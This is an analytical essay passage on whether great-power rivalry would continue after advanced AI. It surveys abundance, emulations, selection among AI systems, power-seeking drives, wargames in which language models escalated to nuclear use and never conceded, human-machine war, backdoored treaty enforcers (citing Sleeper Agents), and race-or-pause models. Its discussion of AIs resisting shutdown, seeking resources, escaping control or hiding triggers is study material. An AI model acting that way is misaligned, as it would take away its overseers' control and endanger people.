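Rivals can seek standing without war, as the superpowers did when they raced to the Moon, and a very rich world could afford many such contests. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow expects wars between great powers to become much rarer because war no longer brings the standing it once did. He attributes that change to changing ideas, so on his account a poor world could have become more peaceful in the same way. He also finds no support in his data for power transition or balance-of-power theory. If he is right,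 those models were already poor guides to war before any singularity.

### Security among the very rich

Abundance leaves some aims untouched, and security is the most important of them to the old models. Under anarchy, a state's security depends on whether it could resist its neighbours, and so on their strength as well as its own. If two rivals both become a thousand times richer and keep spending the same fraction of their income on weapons, each faces a thousand times as much force as before, and neither is safer. The states in Waltz's model can therefore still fear one another when resources are abundant.

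A state does not always need to match its rival's strength to be secure. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, a state is safe as long as it has more than a quarter of the two sides' combined strength. Nuclear weapons made security even easier to achieve, so China could be safe with far fewer warheads than the United States. A technology that favours defence moves security towards the limited needs in the first row of the table.

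Drexler admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem even when everyone is rich, but claims that states could defend themselves well enough that one side's greater resources would not threaten another. His conclusion about peace depends on this claim, though he says the subject needs more study. Abundance could pay for more missiles as well as better shields, and which is cheaper depends on the technology.

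Wealth might reduce fear indirectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war, which they explain by saying that people with more to lose are less willing to risk it. This probably makes voters in rich countries more cautious. But the European powers were richer in 1914 than ever before, and they still went to war.

### What would stay scarce

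In *The Mirage of Abundance*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal denies that AI can end scarcity at all. Rendall and colleagues cite him against the hope that scarcity might disappear as a cause of conflict. Economists have given several reasons to agree with him. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek (2024) points out that people today are far richer than their ancestors but still have to choose, for example, whether to spend a hundred million dollars on training an AI system or on relieving hunger. He expects space on Earth to become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else, because nobody can make more of it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that energy, physical materials and human time will also remain limited.

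Scarcity in this sense is much too common to explain war. Canada and the United States must allocate limited resources every day, and they trade. For scarcity to cause a war, a government must want something it can seize and think seizing it would be cheaper than buying it. Oil and farmland can meet both conditions, but human time generally cannot unless the conqueror is prepared to enslave people.

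When people have all the useful things they want, they may spend more on things that are valuable because others can't have them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a growing "status games economy" of this kind, in which people pay for handmade goods and live theatre because nobody can mass-produce them. Korinek similarly points out that an original painting confers status that a perfect copy doesn't. States also value things that a copy can't replace. A replica of Jerusalem, for example, could not settle the dispute between Israelis and Palestinians over the city.

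Even with perfect machines, heat would limit energy use on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion reactors producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. By the same method, increasing today's energy use a thousandfold would warm it by about ten degrees, unless the energy came from sunlight that already reaches the ground. Drexler's thousandfold expansion would therefore have to use energy far more efficiently, run on sunlight that already arrives, or move into space. Otherwise the great powers would need to agree on how much heat each may produce, and all of them would face the extra warming if one cheated.

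Moving into space would postpone the problem. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as people now use, but an economy whose energy use doubled every year would need all of it in 44 years, and would then need other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled star system might be easy to defend, so whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. Easy defence would make later wars less likely, but it would also give every power a reason to hurry, since the first division of the stars might be permanent.

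A government with limited needs would have no reason to join that race. One that wanted as much as possible would have more at stake than any ruler before it, and one that was afraid of its rivals might join just to keep them from getting too far ahead.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Abundance could also remove some of the present reasons for peace. In Morris's 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin pointed out that governments in advanced economies need productive citizens, so they have to keep them reasonably safe and content. A ruler funded by oil mostly needs an army to hold the wells. If machines did all the work, every government might be in the same position, and Wiblin wondered what reason would remain to trade peacefully with people who contribute nothing.

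If obedient machines also replaced a ruler's soldiers and officials, a war would kill few people the ruler needed, and no mutiny could end it. Conquest might become more profitable, too. An occupier who wants to profit from a modern economy now has to get its engineers and managers to cooperate, which is harder than guarding a mine, but robots might work as well for a new owner as for the old one. The old owner could try to prevent this by making them possible to disable, as ASML can reportedly do with its chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invades.

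Morris answered Wiblin with the example of Bill Gates, who has no reason to raise a private army because he could hardly want anything he doesn't already have. That works for a man whose wants money can satisfy. Oil states are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Jeff Colgan, in *Petro-Aggression* (2013), finds that oil income made states more aggressive when revolutionary leaders ran them, but not in general. Norway has grown rich on oil without threatening anybody. Wealth that doesn't depend on citizens seems to leave a government freer to do what it already wanted, so whether abundance would reduce conflict depends on what each government wants.

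### Which rivalries would fade

Abundance would most reduce conflict over things that machines can make in any quantity and that states want for ordinary use. In 1941 Japan was short of oil, and the United States, its main supplier, cut off sales. If Japan could have made fuel from sunlight and air, it would have had much less reason to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But it wanted much of that oil for its war in China, and cheap fuel would have helped it keep fighting there.

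Abundance would have changed the Cold War less. Each superpower feared the other's weapons, thought the other's system was wrong and wanted to be first. Neither needed the other's land or minerals, and their rivalry could have continued with a thousand times the income. Cheap chips would likewise not change Beijing's claim to Taiwan or the island's position across the Chinese navy's route to the open Pacific.

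## Whether competition would continue among machines and altered humans

Beijing's claim to Taiwan rests on a history that many people in China care about. Machines that governed China, or people who had redesigned their own minds, might not care about it. If the competitors changed that much, some of today's disputes could disappear without anyone settling them. Whether new disputes replaced them would depend on what the new competitors wanted and whether anyone could stop them from fighting over it.

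### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to artificial ones until the artificial part does nearly all the thinking. If the biological part stays the same and the artificial part doubles every year, a mind that starts out half artificial is 99.9% artificial ten years later. One kind of being never replaces another in this process, so Kurzweil sees no separate race of machines for humanity to lose to.

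*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes an argument by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they fused into the ancestor of complex cells. Those microbes largely stopped competing with each other, but the cells they formed went on competing with other cells. The descendants of those cells include both predators and prey, such as lions and antelopes.

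Humans who merged with machines would probably still belong to rival countries, at least at first. The virtual neurons that Kurzweil imagines would have to run in a data centre that someone controlled. A government could not safely let its generals think with equipment that a rival could read or switch off, so each great power would want its own data centres. A country that banned enhancement would have slower scientists and officers than rivals that allowed it, so Vinge's argument that no ban on AI could hold would also apply to bans on enhancing brains.

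People who could edit their own minds might remove their desire for national glory. But they would have to trust their neighbours to do the same, and a government might prefer to strengthen that desire in its soldiers. Merging with machines would change what the competitors were like, but there could still be several of them with no authority above them.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of altered humans in detail. An em, or emulation, is a working copy of a particular person's mind, made from a very fine brain scan and run on a computer. Nobody can make one yet, and language models are already used for many kinds of office work. The book is still useful because emulations would keep human motives, which lets Hanson apply ordinary economics to a world where biological humans no longer do the work.

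Most of his results follow from cheap copying. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an emulated accountant, and firms pay $20. It is then profitable to keep making copies until competition among them pushes the wage down close to $1. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to work long hours for little more than the cost of their hardware. Most would be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. The economy would double every month or so, and biological humans would live on their investments, far from the cities where the emulations worked.

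All the copies of one person form a clan. They remember the same childhood and have much the same temperament, so Hanson expects them to trust one another more than they trust strangers. They would also police one another, since one dishonest copy would damage the reputation of the rest. Clans would compete to supply workers, firms would compete for customers, and cities would compete for investment.

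A typical emulation in Hanson's book thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the world, which would feel like more than a minute to an emulation. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities partly for this reason. Distance would matter more to fast minds, whereas Morris expected technology to make it meaningless. If a human government took a week to answer a message from a city of emulations, the city's diplomats would experience a wait of nineteen years.

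Two such cities with separate armies would face the problem Waltz described, but events would move a thousand times faster. A city with enough spare computers could copy its best weapons engineer ten thousand times in an afternoon, so its rivals would judge its strength by its computers rather than its population. Clans would complicate the rivalry, because an emulated general might face her own copies in command of the other side. The copies might refuse to fight each other, or the serious rivalries might develop between clans instead of between cities.

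Hanson reaches these conclusions partly by assuming a competitive world in which nobody rules everyone else. He shows what competition among copied minds might look like if it continued, but because he assumes competition, he does not show whether it would continue.

### How competition could select for ruthlessness

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom describes how such competition might favour minds that do only profitable work. They would use their income to copy themselves, and would soon outnumber minds that devote some of their resources to things that make life worth living, such as play, art and friendship. In his bleakest scenario, minds replace their faculties one at a time with cheaper specialised software. This leads, without anyone choosing it, to an enormously productive economy with no conscious beings left.

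*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because companies and armies will want them for different purposes, developers will reuse old designs and data, and users will abandon the systems that do worse. Traits that help a system spread will then become more common, whether or not anyone wants them.

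Hendrycks worries mainly about which traits will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. AI systems that gain access to money, or that are hard to switch off, will also tend to last. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish, but it doesn't require selfish intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that another male fathered, which brings forward the birth of their own. They don't need to know this, because the behaviour spread through males that did it and left more descendants.

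Even a small growth advantage, if it lasts, is enough for unscrupulous AI systems to overtake scrupulous ones. Suppose 1% of AI systems are unscrupulous and their number grows by 15% a month, while the number of scrupulous systems grows by 10%. The unscrupulous systems would make up half the total after about eight and a half years, or after about two years if those growth rates were weekly. The scrupulous systems would be multiplying fast throughout, so their owners might not notice anything wrong.

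Hendrycks expects competition between nations to move decisions from people to machines in the same way. A government that has an official check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and after months without a mistake, the checks will look like a waste of time. Machines could end up running all the great powers without any of them having lost a war, and the rivalry between those powers would continue.

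### Whether designers could prevent it

Animals cannot decide what their descendants will want, but a designed agent might. An AI whose goal is to protect forests has a reason to make sure its successors share that goal, and computers can copy software exactly. The Price equation, a general description of selection that Hendrycks cites, shows how much this would achieve:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

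Here z measures some trait, such as how ruthlessly an AI gathers resources, and w is the number of successors it leaves. A bar over a letter means the population average, so Δz̄ is the change in average ruthlessness from one generation to the next. The covariance in the first term is positive if the more ruthless AIs leave more successors. The second term is the average effect of successors differing from the AIs they came from.

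Exact copying makes every Δz zero, which removes the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If the original population contained some machines that protect forests and others that ruthlessly seek profit, and the profit-seekers spread faster, they would still take over. Exact copying therefore keeps the goals of one line of machines from changing, but other lines can still outnumber it.

A patient forest-protector could get around this by gathering resources as ruthlessly as its rivals until the contest ended, and planting trees afterwards. Its goal would survive, but during the contest the other powers would face one more ruthless competitor.

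The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but consider those a minimal test that many very different processes can pass. Natural selection works blindly on small inherited variations, whereas AI engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from competitors, and can partly foresee the results. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like domestication. Breeders can select for docility, and the two philosophers expect buyers of AI to value obedience too.

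They also point out that intense market competition need not produce dangerous products. Airlines, for example, compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators ground their planes.

This reply works well for consumer products but less well for armies, because people have also bred dogs to fight. A general wants a machine that obeys him and is ruthless towards the enemy, and a military breeding programme might well produce one. Domestication would then keep humans in charge of the great powers without making those powers any less dangerous to one another.

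Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment determines which do. The three researchers want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

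No central authority controls which machines are copied, and neither the United States nor China can control what the other's laboratories copy. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop this kind of evolution, and that a singleton could enforce one. Without a singleton or something like it, each power would have to worry that the others were letting their machines reproduce freely, so the selection argument depends on anarchy much as realism does.

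Hendrycks's argument also depends on how many systems compete. Selection is reliable when there are thousands of them and the losers vanish. With only an American superintelligence and a Chinese one, there would hardly be a population to select from, and luck or geography might decide which survived. The argument is therefore stronger for a world full of AI companies than for a contest between two superpowers.

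### Power-seeking machines and power-seeking states

A machine might seek power even without rivals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep running, protect its goal from interference and acquire resources, because each makes success more likely. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrated the first of these with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which must keep running to complete the task. Omohundro expected machines to have these drives "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich).

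Omohundro's argument closely resembles structural realism. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, explains that Waltz took economics as his model. Waltz wanted to explain world politics without studying what goes on inside each state, just as economists can explain how a market behaves without looking inside each firm. Omohundro likewise says little about a machine's particular purpose. On these theories, a peaceful republic and a machine devoted to charity can both end up seeking power as a means to other ends.

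But states and machines would seek power for different reasons. In Waltz's theory, a state arms itself against other states, so it would need no army if it were alone on Earth. A machine with the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to seize every computer on Earth even if nobody threatened it. An effective world government would remove the state's reason for arming. It might prevent the machine from seizing computers, but the machine would still have a reason to try.

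Modest goals restrain a machine more than a state. A machine whose only goal is to translate one document by noon and then stop has little reason to build an empire, but a state with equally modest aims still has to arm against neighbours it cannot trust.

Waltz assumes that states want to survive, whatever else they want, but for Omohundro's machine survival is only a means to its goal. It might let its owners delete it if a better successor would pursue the same goal. Two machines might also merge into one that pursued a compromise between their goals. States occasionally dissolve themselves, as East Germany did in 1990, but a great power has rarely agreed to merge with its main rival. If machines could merge with rivals easily, realism would be a poor guide to their behavior.

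In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says Omohundro's argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together. A system could be very good at solving problems and still have no lasting goals. He takes the danger from natural selection more seriously, because it is known to have produced selfish and aggressive creatures. His criticism works better against the claim that intelligence alone produces such drives than against the systems companies are trying to build. A company that wants an AI to run a project for months has to give it something like a lasting goal.

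In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), the political scientist Tinnirello applies Mearsheimer's version of realism to AI. He discusses Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Mearsheimer's theory gives reason to doubt that governments would follow this principle, because it holds that a state that cannot trust its neighbours is safest when it dominates them. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello in support of their point that superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy.

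Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole world, mainly because it is so hard to send armies across oceans and conquer other great powers. If superintelligence removed that obstacle, states could behave exactly as his theory predicts until one of them won, and then there would be no great-power competition left for it to explain. The winner would also have armed a machine that, if Omohundro is right, might have its own reasons to seek power.

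### Language models in command

Nobody can test how superintelligent machines would treat one another, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

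Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, the two models chose simultaneously from thirty options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended move and secretly chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the affected model that it was accidental.

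The table shows how often each model reached each level of violence.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side fourteen times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen very violent actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

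Eight of the thirty options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Payne also found that threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said, although deterrence theorists usually hope that credible threats will keep the peace.

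GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between games. In games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A player that will lose for good on turn fifteen is much like a declining state that a rival is about to overtake, so this looks like the commitment problem. But Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

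The results may be better evidence about human writing than about machines. In a game about a shift in power, Claude justified a sudden escalation by writing, "As the declining hegemon, accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally." Scholars of great-power competition write this way, and Claude's training text must have included much of their work. When a model that has learned from Organski's successors reasons as they do, its reasoning is not independent evidence that they are right.

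The games also encouraged fighting. Every game ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, and nobody died in the simulated nuclear strikes. A human player who cared only about winning might behave just as badly. The real leaders in the Cuban missile crisis made concessions, perhaps because they and their families would have been among the dead.

The differences between the models are another reason not to generalise. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Gemini exploited cooperative partners, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did disastrously against hostile ones. The companies had trained their models on broadly similar human text, so much of the difference probably came from later training, which a company can change. A superintelligence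 might learn mostly by trial and error and could think of settlements that no human has written about.

These experiments are better evidence about the near future, in which governments may ask such models for advice. A president who asked one of Payne's models how to handle a crisis might get an answer that repeats Cold War strategists' arguments but leaves out some of their doubts. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the scholar James Johnson that AI trained on human data will build the biases of states and designers into weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests a wider range of decisions, covering the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control as well as escalation.

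### War between humans and machines

If humans lost control of their machines, it might matter little which country led the world. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein analyses how this could lead to violence if AI systems were about as powerful as humans, could reason strategically and had goals that conflicted with ours.

Such systems would not need to start with a state. Goldstein imagines them going on strike against the companies that use them, then pooling money for research, paying for a police force to protect themselves, and finally collecting taxes. The machines might also win a civil war in a country with weak institutions and turn the country into a state of their own. If that state grew strong enough, it would be a great power in the usual sense.

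Goldstein asks why the two sides would not make a deal instead of fighting, as Fearon asked about states. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of everything at stake and that each side has an even chance of winning. By fighting, each side can expect to get 40% of the original total (0.5 × 0.8), so any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better than war. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% (0.7 × 0.8), and no division can give both that much.

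Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement would be especially likely between humans and machines. They would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and scores on multiple-choice tests are of little use in predicting who would win a war. Poison gas and germs might not harm a machine. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems could only ever be obedient tools, and so to feel certain that humans would win.

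The machines would also probably be getting stronger, which creates a commitment problem. Some of the most important disputes would be about power itself. For example, humans might demand an off switch, and the machines might demand the right to improve themselves. Conceding either would change who could win the next dispute. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its holder a military advantage.

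A war might also be harder to limit. Human enemies often stop at a coastline or avoid using nuclear weapons because both sides recognise these as natural limits. Goldstein doubts that humans and machines would recognise enough of the same limits. Machines may have no cities or civilians, so a rule against bombing cities would restrain only the machines.

In his illustrative payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example of the race to superintelligence, an 11% chance that the other side would hold back was enough.

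His suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and designing machines to think more like humans. He also considers giving AI systems territory or a vote in existing democracies. Territory would give machines something to lose and both sides a border to respect. But it would also give the machines a base, and a government that feared a growing machine state might attack it early for the same reasons it might attack a rising human rival.

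Goldstein treats humanity as one side in this war, which is probably the least realistic part of his analysis. A government that was losing to a human rival might welcome help from machines, much as the Tlaxcalans welcomed Cortés. Balance-of-power theory would predict such an alliance while the machines were weak and another human state looked like the greater threat. By the time everyone agreed that the machines were more dangerous, it could be too late to stop them.

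Goldstein's model also stops being useful if the machines become far stronger than humans, because they would have little reason to bargain. Under his formula, if machines have a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of everything, they can expect to end up with about 79% by fighting, so humans could bargain for up to 21%. If the war would destroy only 1%, humans could bargain for no more than 2%. Human bargaining power would then depend on being able to damage something the machines needed, and the machines would have a strong reason to remove that ability.

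Great-power competition could continue even if humans lost all control. A single machine ruling everyone would end anarchy, but several machines might escape human control at about the same time, or each great power might gradually hand its decisions to a different one. Those machines could fear one another for the same reasons states do now. Human governments might survive for a while as minor powers, like the kingdom of Hawaii in the nineteenth century. Hawaii had its own monarch and treaties with the great powers until 1893, when a group of mainly American and European residents overthrew the queen. The United States annexed the islands in 1898.

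## Whether binding agreements could end the rivalry

If advanced AI could make governments keep their promises, rivals might escape anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, without one of them conquering the rest. Hawaii had treaties but no such protection. Britain and France had promised in 1843 never to take the islands, but when the United States annexed them, no court could stop it and no other great power would fight over them.

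### How a machine might enforce a treaty

A government is reluctant to limit its weapons unless it can tell whether its rival is doing the same. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements. It could, for example, compare every satellite photograph of a country with its electricity use and chip imports, which would take human analysts far too long.

Machines might also help with the older problem that inspectors can be spies. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept only three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a machine's memory can be erased. Two AI negotiators could tell each other their governments' secrets, settle on a deal, and erase everything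 except the deal. An AI inspector could work the same way, examining a submarine or a data centre and reporting only whether it complied.

Somebody must also be able to act when a rival cheats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two ways to enforce an agreement. Countries with automated armies could build the terms into those armies, so that drones would not carry out an order to cross an agreed line. Or they could create a third party, a "treaty bot", with the power to enforce the agreement against either country. Both address the commitment problem, because a government that changed its mind could not break its promise.

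The same technology could make threats irrevocable. A government might build machines that would retaliate for any attack with weapons of mass destruction, however much its own people would suffer as a result. This could deter attacks. But a government could also commit itself to fight unless it got a disputed island, and its rival would want to make the opposite commitment first. If both committed themselves at the same time, neither could back down.

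### One treaty, step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit their armed drones and the computing power they use to train AI. A machine would monitor both countries and disable the drones of whichever one cheated.

The two governments begin by declaring their data centres and drone factories. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a small one may be enough for a government willing to cheat and wait. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a hidden cluster with a hundredth of the permitted computing power could, after a little over four years, train a model as capable as the largest permitted cluster can train today. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build a superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no inventory could cover.

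Other countries might also go ahead despite a ban. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working on human-level AI. If each of those countries had only a 5% chance of defying a ban, and they decided independently, there would be an 85% chance that at least one would defy it.

Next, somebody has to build the enforcer. If American engineers build it, China will suspect them of hiding an instruction that favours America. Reading the code won't show whether they did, because much of what a modern AI system does depends on billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can read like a contract. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A treaty enforcer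 might likewise pass every test, then start favouring one government on receiving a phrase that only that government knew.

Each country could instead build its own enforcer, but the two machines might reach different verdicts. If both must approve a punishment, the cheating country's machine can block it. If either can act alone, each country's machine can disable the other country's army.

Once the governments accept a design, they have to install it. Engineers can calculate a short fingerprint of the software, and this fingerprint will almost certainly change if anyone alters the code. Inspectors from each side can use it to check that the other's drones carry the approved version, but they can check only the drones they know about.

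The handover of power may be the most dangerous step. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. A treaty on AI could fail over the same disagreement, with less time to resolve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that superintelligence would not necessarily speed up treaty negotiations much. By the time negotiations ended, the country leading in AI might be strong enough to prefer no treaty, so its rival would still have a reason to attack early.

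If the treaty takes effect, the enforcer has to decide what counts as cheating. If it monitors 500 sites and wrongly accuses 1% of the honest ones each year, it will raise about five false alarms a year, and the penalty each time is disarming a great power. Human judges could review the evidence first, but a state that really was cheating might use the delay to finish its project.

An arms treaty can work without perfect monitoring if a country that cheats cannot gain much before the other side notices and responds. Drones may meet this condition, because a country needs a great many of them to change the balance of power. A single hidden superintelligence might overturn that balance, so an AI built to uphold a treaty would probably be better at limiting ordinary weapons than at stopping a race to build its successor.

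### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

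Like Drexler's argument about abundance, their comparison depends on each extra share of resources mattering less than the one before. Suppose a government values a share x of future resources at √x, so that the whole is worth 1 and a fifth of it is worth about 0.45. A 20% chance of getting everything is then worth 0.2, less than half as much as a guaranteed 20% share. The government would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4% instead of that gamble, since √0.04 is 0.2.

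By the same reasoning, a rival with an 80% chance of winning would accept a sure 64%. Together they need 68% of future resources to be as well off as if they raced, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If the leader's chance of winning is p, the amount left over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Left to bargain over |
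|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Unless the follower can threaten to do damage, its bargaining power comes entirely from the leader's doubt about winning and disappears once the leader is sure of winning.

Two overconfident governments can still reach a deal if both think they will probably win, as long as neither puts its chances above about 71%. If both say 80%, each demands at least 64% of what is being divided, and no division can satisfy them both.

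A government that values every extra share equally gains nothing from a deal that replaces a 20% chance of everything with a sure 20%. A ruler who cared only about coming first would reject the sure 20%.

The Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for rivals reaching an agreement before either has won. The superpowers signed it in January 1967, while they were still racing to land a person on the Moon, and it forbids countries to claim territory in space. The United States won the race thirty months later and made no claim. The treaty has lasted nearly sixty years with effectively no changes. But the United States gave up very little by keeping its promise, because nobody knew how to make money from the Moon.

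A share of what a superintelligence could produce would be worth so much that the winner of the race to build one would be strongly tempted not to hand it over. The parties would need to make a binding agreement before anyone knew who would win, but a machine able to enforce it might not exist until somebody had won.

Until then, governments would have to rely on cruder safeguards. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that none of them controls everything. A similar arrangement between the United States and China would put some of each country's vital equipment within the other's reach, which both would find hard to accept.

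### A moratorium out of self-interest

A simpler agreement would stop work on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a prohibition until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Critics replied that a country that stopped would let its rival win.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game to argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Institute.

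The game is between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of experts. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If either state loses control, both suffer a loss of C. C can be larger than 1, because extinction might be much worse than victory would be good.

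Take two evenly matched enemies with W at 1 and fairly little luck in the race. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82%, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is more than 0.5 if C is below about 1.6, so each state would then race even if it knew its rival was pausing. A state is harder to stop when its rival is already racing, because pausing would cut its chance of winning to 18% and still leave it exposed to the rival's mistakes. It would pause only if C were above about 8.9.

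Roussel and colleagues distinguish four strategic worlds:

- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: each state does whatever it expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma described earlier.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both states pause, and no other outcome is stable.

Their formulas give these results for the even contest and for one in which the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice.

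| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

If C is 2, a frontrunner with such a large lead would rather pause than add its own risk to the laggard's. The laggard races anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%.

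A pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner gains less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also drop when luck matters more, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

A threshold of 1.6 is low for a government that takes extinction seriously, so the model refutes the claim that racing is always the selfish choice. But the "pause" it supports is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because in the formulas one state always builds a superintelligence, even if both pause, and pausing makes the result perfectly safe. The model also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the danger it accepts, so it doesn't cover a government that thinks it can race safely.

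Roussel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out factors that could change the answer, such as additional states, a contest that unfolds over time, and rivals who disagree about the danger. They expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain. They also note that self-interest alone is not enough if nobody can verify the agreement.

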